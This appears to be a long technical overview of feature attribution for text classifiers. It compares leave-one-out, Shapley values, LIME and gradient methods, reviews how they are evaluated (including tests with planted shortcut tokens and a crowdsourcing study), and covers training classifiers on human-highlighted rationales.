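All of these attributions are correct calculations on a classifier with no hidden parts, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the classifier's output changes when only one word is removed. Shapley values divide the difference in output between the empty text and the full text among the words. LIME describes the classifier's average behaviour in a neighbourhood whose size depends on the bandwidth. Leave-one-out suits a developer who wants to know which single deletion would change the label, and Shapley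 values suit one who wants shares that add up.

A person explaining why "not good" is negative would probably highlight both words. In the longer text "the film is not good", the toy classifier ignores the first three words. Leave-one-out ranks "not" and "good" above the rest, for a plausibility AUC of 100%. The Shapley value of "good" is 0, which ties it with "the", "film" and "is". If each tie counts as half, the AUC for Shapley values is 75%. It is lower because the two effects of "good" cancel out, which does not mean that Shapley values are less faithful.

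Another option is to score groups of words. To measure how strongly two words interact, one can add the output with both words to the output with neither, then subtract the outputs with each word alone. On the toy classifier this gives −2 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −4, the coefficient of gn. Ju and colleagues use a more general measure of this kind to merge words, adjacent or not, step by step into larger groups. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

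### Cost and random variation

Leave-one-out runs the classifier once on the full text and once for each word, so a 25-word sentence takes 26 runs. Exact Shapley values require a run on every subset of the words, or 2²⁵ (about 34 million) runs for the same sentence. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 inputs. For longer texts, the software either adds the words in randomly sampled orders or uses Kernel SHAP on a random sample of subsets. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many random orders.

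With a small sample, the attributions depend heavily on chance. Yang and colleagues explained a BERT sentiment classifier's decisions on 500 Yelp reviews, repeating each explanation with five random seeds (the numbers that start a random generator). They then measured the correlation between the token rankings from different runs, where 1 means the rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

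| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by both top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

Published work commonly uses either 200 or 2,000 copies. At 200, two runs on the same review and classifier shared only about one of their five top tokens, so a reader of a single run could easily mistake noise for a finding about the model. The problem got worse with longer texts and was already severe at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this happens because particular words and phrases have large effects on the label, while a small sample covers few of the many combinations in a long text.

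They also trained a second network to predict the attributions directly. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per review and gives the same attributions every time. But it needs attributions to learn from, and computing them for 5,000 reviews at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one graphics card. It also estimates a new review's attributions from what it learned on other reviews, without running the classifier on altered copies of the new review.

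LIME also relies on random copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's attributions stabilize with enough copies, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so it doesn't show that 5,000 copies are enough for a long review. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it involves no sampling.

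### Texts unlike any in the training data

Deleting words at random produces fragments such as "film the not". A common objection to perturbation methods is that the classifier never saw such texts in training, so a drop in its confidence might be caused by the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of a particular word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject that form of the objection. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change. Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that the training data did not cover, the output depends largely on factors such as the model's random initialization.

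They give the example of a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a decision, the software replaces the word with the mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask token never occurred in this training, so the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary, yet every attribution depends on that output.

This objection applies to some methods more than others. If the toy classifier arbitrarily gave the empty text a score of 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values for "not good" would change from 0 and −2 to −0.5 and −2.5. Leave-one-out would still give −2 and −4, because it never uses the empty text for a two-word sentence. The objection also applies to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, particularly sufficiency, which often keeps only a small part of the text.

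One reply is to replace words with something the model can handle better than a gap. Yang and colleagues used the padding token, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes LIME with a token for unknown words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove the same random tokens, and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less foreign to the model. The two best methods were inserting the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed positions. On film-review sentences, accuracy for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. For BERT, it was up to 10.45 points lower with all-zero embeddings than with the mask token. However, the mask token does not appear in an ordinary classifier's training data.

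Infilling replaces the missing word with real ones. A language model proposes words that fit the gap, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by how likely each word is. For "___ good" it might propose "very" or "really". In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method and required much more computation, possibly because the new words carry sentiment of their own, particularly when most of the text is missing and the language model has little context.

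Infilling also gives a small attribution to a word that is easy to guess from its context, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. If the language model gives "not" a probability of 10% in the gap and the rest to words that don't affect the toy classifier's score, the average score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and the attribution of "not" shrinks from −4 to −3.6. If the probability of "not" were 100%, its attribution would be 0.

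Hase and colleagues prefer to change the classifier's training. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, so that altered texts are no longer new to the model. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with removed tokens rose by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

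In the deletion tests, LIME's comprehensiveness was lower for the retrained models on all five datasets in the main comparison. On a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, it fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier results, because it is easier to find deletions that sharply reduce a model's confidence when the model has never seen deletions. But the new training also taught the models to keep their answer when most of the text is missing, which would lower comprehensiveness by itself.

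Someone who has only the outputs of a finished model cannot use this remedy. Even a developer who can retrain would be explaining a new classifier instead of the original one. Keeping the label also creates errors in the training data. If "not" is deleted from "not good", the classifier receives "good" as an example of a negative text. Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that the retraining removes all influence of the random starting point.

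## How attribution methods are used and tested on text classifiers

A classifier can do well on a test set and still rely on a spurious correlation, because the test texts often contain the same correlation as the training texts. Developers use attribution largely to catch such cases. For example, some reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews that researchers often use to train sentiment classifiers, state a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers relied on the rating and largely ignored the rest of the review.

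### From a class score to a list of words

The developer first chooses which class to explain, and usually takes that class's score before the softmax as the output. The choice matters most when the classifier is wrong, because attributions for the predicted class show which words led to the mistake, while those for the correct class show which words counted toward the right answer. Attention weights don't offer this choice, since they are the same for every class.

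The software then computes a score for every token. BERT splits less common words into pieces, so researchers have to choose how to combine the pieces' scores into one score for the word. Suppose "horrendous" becomes three pieces that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The word scores 0.6 if the software adds them, 0.2 if it averages them and 0.3 if it takes the largest. Adding preserves completeness, so it suits integrated gradients and Shapley values. Saliency scores are never negative, so adding them favours words with many pieces. Some researchers leave the pieces separate. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) lists "mor" among the top tokens of a comment that contains the word "moron".

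The developer usually sees the result as a heatmap, with stronger colours for larger scores, or as a list of the k highest-scoring words, and looks for words that should not matter. But different methods can score the same word differently. Bastings and colleagues show four explanations of one BERT decision about a sentence that mentions "eastwood". The name scored highest in the sentence under saliency, lowest under input × gradient and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain actors with good reviews could not tell from these scores whether the suspicion was right.

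Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what a missing word means, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the heatmap.

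### Finding patterns across many texts

A heatmap explains one decision, and reading thousands of them takes too long. Ebert and colleagues therefore convert each heatmap into a list of numbers that a program can compare. The list has one position for every token in BERT's vocabulary. Each position holds the token's saliency if the token is among the five highest-scoring in the text, and 0 otherwise. Two reviews get similar lists if the classifier relied on the same tokens in both, even if one review is much longer. A standard clustering algorithm can then group similar lists.

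Ebert and colleagues applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, and divided them into five clusters. In four clusters, the top tokens were words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Almost all the reviews in that cluster (98%) contained a numerical rating, so a developer who opened a few of them would have found the shortcut without already suspecting it. But the cluster contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings, and most of the rest had at most one digit among their five top tokens. Clustering the reviews by BERT's own vector for each text did not isolate the ratings. In the best cluster, 12% of reviews had ratings, compared with 10% in the whole sample.

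The same technique exposed a flaw in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. More than 1% of the test comments were automatically generated and began with "redirect talk:", which apparently pushed the classifier strongly towards the non-toxic label.

Ebert and colleagues also checked the results by inserting the ten tokens with the highest average saliency in toxic training comments, one at a time, into 10,000 non-toxic comments. This raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for tokens chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label. The test provides evidence of faithfulness because it measures the classifier's response. But the token lists leave out word order, so this approach cannot find a shortcut that depends on it.

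### Comparing methods on five measures

By 2020 researchers had many attribution methods and conflicting advice about which to use. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the main methods on three tasks, using datasets that all came with human rationales. In the first task, natural language inference, the classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, and of tweets, which averaged about 20.

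For each task, they trained BERT and two older kinds of network: a CNN, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, and an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. They trained five copies of each model from different random seeds and kept five untrained copies for comparison.

The methods were saliency, input × gradient, guided backpropagation (which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU), leave-one-out with a zero embedding for the missing token, sampled Shapley values and LIME. Integrated gradients was not included. For the gradient methods, each token's list of numbers was reduced to one score, both by the L2 norm and by the average. For input × gradient, the average is the usual dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions, so it ranks tokens the same way the dot product does. The L2 norm ignores whether a token raised or lowered the classifier's score.

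Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties:

- **Agreement with human rationales.** They computed the average precision of the attributions for the correct label, with the human rationale as the right answer.
- **Faithfulness.** They replaced 10% of the tokens with the mask token, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring tokens. They plotted the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally) against the share of masked tokens. A smaller area under the curve is better, because it means performance fell sooner.
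- **Confidence indication.** If a classifier is sure of its answer, its top tokens should have high attributions for that class and low ones for the others. They trained a logistic regression to predict the classifier's confidence from these differences and measured its average error.
- **Rationale consistency.** They gave the same text to two copies of a network, and measured how much the internal activations differed and how much the attributions differed. A good method should give a high correlation between the two. The untrained copies provided pairs that work very differently.
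- **Dataset consistency.** They made the same comparison for two texts in one network.

The results for BERT on the inference task show how much the measures disagree.

| Method | Agreement with rationales (higher is better) | Area after masking (lower is better) | Rationale consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.311 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.297 |
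| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.215 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.310 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.519 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.356 | 57.0 | −0.102 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.1 | −0.004 |

(The masking result for Shapley values equals the random one down to its standard deviation, so it may be a copying error. On tweets, Shapley values got 53.0 and random scores 56.5.)

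Input × gradient was among the best or the worst methods, depending only on how its values were reduced to one score per token. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens. LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out were the best at indicating the classifier's confidence, as expected, since they work from changes in its output. When all confidence levels were equally represented, the average error on the inference task was 0.158 for Shapley values, 0.258 for the L2 version of input × gradient and 0.276 for random scores. Correlations for dataset consistency were low to moderate throughout.

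Averaged over all five measures, an L2 gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and network, and LIME came first in the other two. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were the best choice, and these methods also took far less computation. But the average gives plausibility as much weight as faithfulness, so a method could do well partly by choosing the words people would choose. Long texts were also a problem. On film reviews, masking BERT's tokens in order of L2 saliency gave an area of 49.1, compared with 49.3 for random order.

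### Planting a shortcut

The masking test has no known right answer, and it runs the classifier on texts unlike its training data. Bastings and colleagues designed a test that avoids both problems by building a known reason for its decisions into the classifier.

In the simplest version, they invented two tokens that did not occur in the data. They copied some of the training texts, inserted one of the two tokens at a random position in each copy, and labeled the copy according to the token alone. They added these copies to the original data, making it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture.

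Next they confirmed that the classifier used the planted tokens. On a test set where every text contained a planted token, the classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time. A classifier trained only on the original data was right 50% of the time on the same texts, which is chance level, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the different shortcuts. So the classifier had learned the shortcut alongside the real task, as classifiers do with ratings in film reviews.

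They also planted two shortcuts that needed a pair of tokens. In one, a token determined the label only if another special token was present. In the other, both tokens had to be present, and whichever came first determined the label. Some training texts contained only one token of a pair and kept their original labels, so that neither token predicted the label by itself.

A faithful method should rank the planted tokens first. Comparing its ranking with human rationales cannot test this, because a person would highlight words from the original review, such as "dull", which the classifier ignored.

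Bastings and colleagues measured the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning first place for a single token and the top two places for a pair. They tested three shortcuts on each of three datasets (short film-review sentences, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments). Averaging their nine results for each method gives the following.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2) | 98% | 61% |
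| LIME, 3,000 copies | 83% | 85% |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 65% | 88% |
| Input × gradient | 44% | 82% |

Saliency was almost perfect on BERT, with a worst result of 87% for a pair of tokens in long IMDB reviews. On the LSTM, it usually found one token of a pair and missed the other. For one kind of pair in the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to check 26 tokens on average to find both. Input × gradient did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

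Success on a simple shortcut did not guarantee success on a harder one. Input × gradient found every single planted token in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in one kind of pair in IMDB. Small settings also mattered. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients with a mask baseline found 69% on BERT when it explained the score and 27% when it explained the probability. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their L2 norm cut saliency's result on BERT from 98% to about 42%. (Averaged saliency did well in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, presumably because they dropped the signs first.)

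Both studies favour L2 gradient methods for BERT, but only Atanasova and colleagues also ranked them highest for LSTMs. The shortcut test is better evidence on faithfulness because the correct answer is known, but it only measures whether a method finds the one decisive clue, not how well it ranks the many weak clues in an ordinary review. Highlighting both tokens of an ordered pair also does not show that their order matters.

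The planted tokens are also artificial, since they always determine the label and never appeared in BERT's initial training. A method that finds them might still miss a real shortcut. The ratings that appear in some IMDB reviews offer a partial check. Ebert and colleagues used L2 saliency because it had done well in the planted-token test, but it ranked the rating near the top in only about half of the reviews that contained one. The classifier may have relied on other words in some of the remaining reviews, and nobody can rule this out without planting the shortcut.

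### Asking people to guess the label

Developers have to read the highlighted words, so it also matters what people can learn from them. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested seven attribution methods on BERT classifiers with 800 crowdworkers. Half of the workers saw texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the other half saw misclassified texts. Each set contained 100 film reviews and 100 news articles from AG News, a dataset with four topics.

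Each worker saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words of a text, in their original positions, with dots in place of the other words. The worker then chose a label or answered "I don't know". Five workers did each task, which counted as a success if the correct label got the most votes. The overall score is a weighted average of the success rates, with more weight on tasks that showed fewer words because they are harder.

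Lu and colleagues compared their ranking for correctly classified texts with several automated measures. Their table includes sufficiency and comprehensiveness results from an earlier study of BERT on film reviews.

| Method | People, film reviews (higher is better) | People, news (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
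| Saliency | 79.5 | 72.9 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 52.1 | 71.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Random scores | 42.9 | 64.1 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

LIME ranked last in the human evaluation, below random words, but first on both deletion tests. The human ranking agreed completely with three other measures, though those covered only two or three of the methods.

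Lu and colleagues take the conflict as a warning against relying on automated measures, because they think people should ultimately decide whether an explanation is interpretable. That is reasonable if the purpose is to show users words they can make sense of, but people's judgments do not make integrated gradients more faithful than LIME. A faithful list of words for the classifier that relied on "subtitled" would not help workers guess the label. In the shortcut test on BERT, LIME found more of the planted tokens than integrated gradients did.

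LIME's result may also be partly due to its settings. Lu and colleagues used the software's default settings for every method. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME needs many altered copies for long texts. On BERT, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its result for ordered pairs in IMDB from 44% to 70%.

Longer word lists did not always help people. With integrated gradients, workers correctly guessed the topic of 79% of the news articles from five words and 80% from forty. For 28 of the 100 film reviews, they guessed correctly from a short list but incorrectly from a longer one, probably because an added word such as "well" can suggest the opposite sentiment. A developer who shows users the top k words therefore has some reason to keep k small.

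Workers found the correct label much less often on misclassified texts. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods work, since a classifier that got the label wrong had presumably relied on misleading words. Integrated gradients was an exception on the news articles. Its top five words led workers to the correct topic for 50 of the 100 articles, compared with 15 for random words, so those words alone cannot explain why the classifier chose a different topic.

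### No guarantee from standard training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in 2026 by the company Guide Labs, argues more generally that ordinary training rewards a model only for correct predictions. Such training does not ensure that the gradient is a good guide to the effect of removing a word, or that the model can handle texts with missing words. Attribution methods applied afterwards "can in principle succeed", but the training does not guarantee that they will.

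The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. One is agreement, which means that the attribution predicts what happens when somebody changes the input. If ΔF is the actual change in the output and Δ̂F is the change that the attribution predicts, then

$$|\Delta F - \hat{\Delta} F| \le \xi$$

for some small tolerance ξ. The other is validity, which means that training prepared the model for the changed input. Gradient methods can fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and perturbation methods can fail on validity because their altered texts are unfamiliar.

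Whether an attribution satisfies agreement depends on which changes to the input are considered. For "not good", input × gradient predicts the effect of deleting either word alone, but because it double counts, it does not predict the effect of deleting both.

Guide Labs promotes its own alternative, a language model called Steerling-8B. Its training includes texts with masked words, much like the retraining that Hase and colleagues proposed for classifiers. Part of its output comes from summing the contributions of concepts with human-readable names. The model does not directly help someone who needs to explain an existing classifier.

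The shortcut experiments show that an attribution method can work well without any guarantee. L2 saliency found 98% of the planted tokens, although BERT was not trained to have informative gradients. The method does not satisfy the agreement condition, because its scores have no sign and do not predict a change in the output. But a developer looking for a shortcut needs only a correct ranking of the tokens, which is a weaker requirement.

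The same experiments also support the criticism. L2 saliency found only 61% of the planted tokens in the LSTM, and input × gradient did almost twice as well on the LSTM as on BERT. A developer could not have predicted these results from the methods alone. Developers can plant a shortcut in their own training data and see which method finds it, but they would be testing a different classifier from the one they want to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that two equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions for the same text, so a good result on the test classifier makes a method more credible but doesn't prove that it works on the original.

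## Training a classifier on the words people highlight

Attribution can show a developer that a classifier relies on the ratings in film reviews, but it doesn't change the classifier. Training on human highlights is meant to change what the classifier relies on. The idea predates the neural networks that now dominate this work.

### Highlighted film reviews in 2007

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted a classifier to learn more from each labelled text. One of them took 1,800 film reviews with known labels and highlighted phrases that supported each label, averaging between eight and nine per review. Their guidelines were to highlight words that would tell someone to see or not see the film, without going out of one's way to mark everything. Annotators could also skim plot summaries, so the highlights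 were incomplete by design.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word in the text and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Write xᵢ for the words in review i, w for the weights, and yᵢ for the label, +1 or −1. Training looks for small weights that put every review on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1:

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$$

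Zaidan and colleagues then made "contrast" copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. A copy lacks some of the evidence, so the classifier should be less sure of its label. If vᵢⱼ is the copy of review i without phrase j, the extra constraint is

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu$$

where μ sets how much less sure it should be. (The classifier may violate either constraint at a cost.) The bracket is the leave-one-out attribution of the phrase, so this was already a way of training on attributions, ten years before the method most researchers now cite. It requires highlighted phrases to matter but does not forbid the classifier to use other words.

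With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of those training reviews gave 91.7%. Training on just 800 reviews, all highlighted, gave 89.3%, slightly better than 1,600 reviews with only labels. Highlighting was therefore a better use of time than labelling twice as many reviews if it no more than doubled the time per review. That was roughly true for three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, but the fourth took 4.5 times as long.

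Later researchers had trouble repeating this success with neural networks. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) reports that attempts to train on highlights had generally failed to raise accuracy significantly. One plausible reason is that a network such as BERT has already learned in its initial training which words express sentiment, whereas the 2007 classifier had to learn every word's weight from the reviews.

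### Adding a penalty to the loss

Hartmann and Sonntag call explanation regularisation the dominant way to learn from highlights. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a text and compute the usual classification loss, which is large if the correct label got a low probability.
2. Compute an attribution for every token.
3. Measure how far the attributions are from the human rationale.
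4. Adjust the parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

The sum is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

where the developer chooses λ, the weight of the explanation loss. The attribution method in step 2 is the guided attribution. It has to be cheap, because the software runs it on every text in every pass through the training data, and its scores must change smoothly with the parameters. Researchers mostly use gradients or attention.

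Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised gradients. They wanted to correct models that are right for the wrong reasons, and reported much better results when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. For a text classifier, with hᵢ = 1 if a person highlighted token i and 0 otherwise, a penalty of this kind is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i (1 - h_i)\,\lVert \nabla_{e_i} s \rVert_2^2$$

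The penalty is zero when tiny changes to the unhighlighted tokens have no effect on the score. It excludes highlighted tokens, so the classification loss alone determines how the classifier uses them. Reducing the penalty slows training because it requires calculating how each gradient changes with the parameters.

### A shortcut in the punctuation

A small example shows what the penalty can do that labels cannot. Suppose every review contains one sentiment word and ends in either an exclamation mark or a full stop. Let g be +1 if the sentiment word is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let p be +1 for an exclamation mark and −1 for a full stop. The score for "positive" is

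$$s = a \cdot g + b \cdot p$$

and the score for "negative" is 0. In the training data, every positive review happens to end in an exclamation mark and every negative one in a full stop, so g and p always agree. The score is then a + b for positive reviews and −(a + b) for negative ones, and the data cannot determine a and b separately. Suppose that a + b = 4 fits the labels well. A classifier with a = 4 and b = 0 uses only the word, one with a = 0 and b = 4 uses only the punctuation, and both give every training review the same score.

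Developers usually add weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Here the penalty is a² + b², which is smallest at a = b = 2. If a reviewer writes "a wonderful film" and ends with a full stop, the score is 2 − 2 = 0, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50.

People would highlight "wonderful" but not the full stop. The gradient of s with respect to p is b, so the explanation loss is b². This loss is smallest at b = 0, which makes a = 4. The same review now scores 4, and the probability of "positive" is 0.98.

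With both weight decay and the gradient penalty, training minimises a² + b² + λb². The solution is b = 4/(2 + λ), and the review with the unexpected full stop scores 4λ/(2 + λ). This score is 0 without the gradient penalty, 2 when λ = 2, and 3.6 when λ = 18. The constraint from 2007 also raises this score. Deleting the sentiment word lowers the score by a, so setting μ = 3 forces a to be at least 3. Weight decay then gives a = 3 and b = 1, so the review scores 2.

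The result depends on how completely annotators highlight the relevant words. Suppose p stands for a second sentiment word that the annotator skipped, and a word's value is 0 when it is missing from a review. The penalty still produces b = 0, so a review that contains only the second word scores 0. Without the penalty, it would have scored 2 or −2, with the correct sign. Zaidan and colleagues did not penalise other words, so highlights that were complete enough for their method may be too sparse for a gradient penalty.

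The penalty's effect also depends on whether it is applied to the score or to the probability. The gradient of the probability can shrink because the probability saturates. At a = b = 2, its gradient with respect to p is 0.035. Doubling both parameters cuts this to 0.0013, yet the classifier still relies on the punctuation as much as on the word, and the review with the full stop still scores 0.

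### Penalising attention, and measuring the gap

When attention is the attribution being guided, the penalty compares the attention weights directly with the highlights, which avoids differentiating a gradient. The developer has to choose how to measure the distance between them, and this affects what training requires.

In the opening "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", the words have attention weights of 0.05, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, and a person highlighted the last two. KL divergence compares two distributions that each sum to 1, so each highlighted word gets a target h̃ᵢ of 0.5. In the table, qᵢ is the model's attribution for token i and n is the number of tokens.

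| Distance | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − hᵢ)² | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ \|qᵢ − hᵢ\| | 0.36 |
| KL divergence | Σ h̃ᵢ ln(h̃ᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.57 |
| Order loss | Σ min(qᵢ / q_max − 1, 0)², over highlighted tokens | 0.11 |

In the order loss, q_max is the largest attribution of any unhighlighted token, here 0.30 for "film". The attribution of "horrendous" is already higher, so the whole loss comes from "extraordinarily". If the weights changed to 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, the order loss would be 0, while the other three losses would still push attention away from "this", "film" and "is". In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) expect this tolerance to help when the highlights contain mistakes.

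The mean squared error cannot reach zero when more than one word is highlighted, because each highlighted word has a target of 1 but the attention weights sum to 1. With two highlighted words, the closest the weights can get is 0.5 each, which leaves an error of 0.10. The more words are highlighted, the further the attention must stay from its target.

### Joint training

A second design gives the network two outputs that share most of their parameters. One predicts the label of the text, and the other predicts for each token whether a person would highlight it. The explanation loss is the error of the second output:

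$$L_{\text{expl}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[h_i \ln \hat h_i + (1-h_i)\ln(1-\hat h_i)\big]$$

Here ĥᵢ is the predicted probability that token i belongs to the rationale. Training doesn't involve an attribution method, so it takes little compute. Learning to predict the highlights is meant to make the network use those words when it predicts the label, but nothing in the loss requires this. In the punctuation example, a second output could learn to mark the sentiment word perfectly with its own parameters, while a and b both stayed at 2. In a real network the two tasks share layers, so the highlights may indirectly affect the predicted label. Hartmann and Sonntag found only one comparison of this design with explanation regularisation, in which joint training needed more examples and did slightly worse.

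### Select, then predict

The third design forces the classifier to use the chosen words by hiding the rest. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes the original version, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola published in 2016. A selector network gives each word a probability of being selected, and the software randomly samples words according to these probabilities. A second network then classifies the text from the selected words alone. Training rewards the selector when the second network predicts the correct label.

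Lei and colleagues did not use human rationales. Their selector learned from the labels, with a penalty on the number of selected words so that it could not simply select everything. Carton and colleagues write the loss of a BERT version as

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{sp}} \sum_i z_i$$

where zᵢ is 1 if the selector keeps token i and 0 if it hides it. To train on human rationales, they replace the second term with a loss for disagreeing with the highlights, like the one in joint training. In the punctuation example, a selector without highlights could keep either the sentiment word or the punctuation mark, since each predicts the label perfectly. A selector trained on highlights would keep the word, and the punctuation would never reach the classifier.

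The guarantee is weaker than it looks because, as Brinner and Zarrieß point out, the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in the kind of word it selects. It might keep a comma when the review is positive and "the" when it is negative. The second network would learn to classify well from this code, but the selected words would not show how the selector reached its decision. Training can also collapse so that the selector keeps all the words or none. Accuracy is often lower than for an ordinary classifier.

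Hiding words also discards useful evidence. Zaidan and colleagues trained one classifier on only the highlighted phrases and another on the reviews with those phrases removed. The first did worse than the second on complete reviews.

### Why λ is hard to set

Developers normally choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out texts. This fails in the punctuation example because held-out texts from the same source contain the same shortcut, so every value of λ gives the same predictions on them. The predictions differ only on texts that break the pattern, and a developer who had plenty of those could add them to the training data.

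Joshi and colleagues saw this with a sentiment classifier trained on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), using input × gradient as the guided attribution. Between λ = 0 and λ = 300, accuracy hardly changed on SST but did change on out-of-domain data. The table gives the average out-of-domain accuracy over product reviews, restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews.

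| λ | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no highlights) | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% |
| 300 | 93.6% |

The dip at 10 has no obvious explanation and may be noise, since each figure comes from only three training runs. Joshi and colleagues decided against choosing λ from such a table, because data used to tune a model no longer counts as out-of-domain. They chose 1, the value at which the explanation loss fell furthest during training. The fall in loss shows that the penalty affects the attributions, but the value of λ with the largest effect on them may not give the best accuracy.

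A value of λ from one paper also means little in another, because the scale of the loss depends on how it is computed. The same attention weights gave a loss of 0.11 or 0.57 above, depending on the distance used, and averaging over tokens instead of summing changes the scale too. Joshi and colleagues mapped attributions to the range 0 to 1 before comparing them with highlights. They found that raw input × gradient values were so small that nearly all of them ended up close to 0.5, and the loss barely changed until they multiplied the values by 100.

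### Better results on unfamiliar texts

Joshi and colleagues also compared distance measures on sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For inference, they trained on e-SNLI, which is based on image captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers many kinds of writing and speech.

| Explanation loss | SST (in-domain) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Full-length film reviews | MNLI (F1) |
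|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Mean squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 54.2 |
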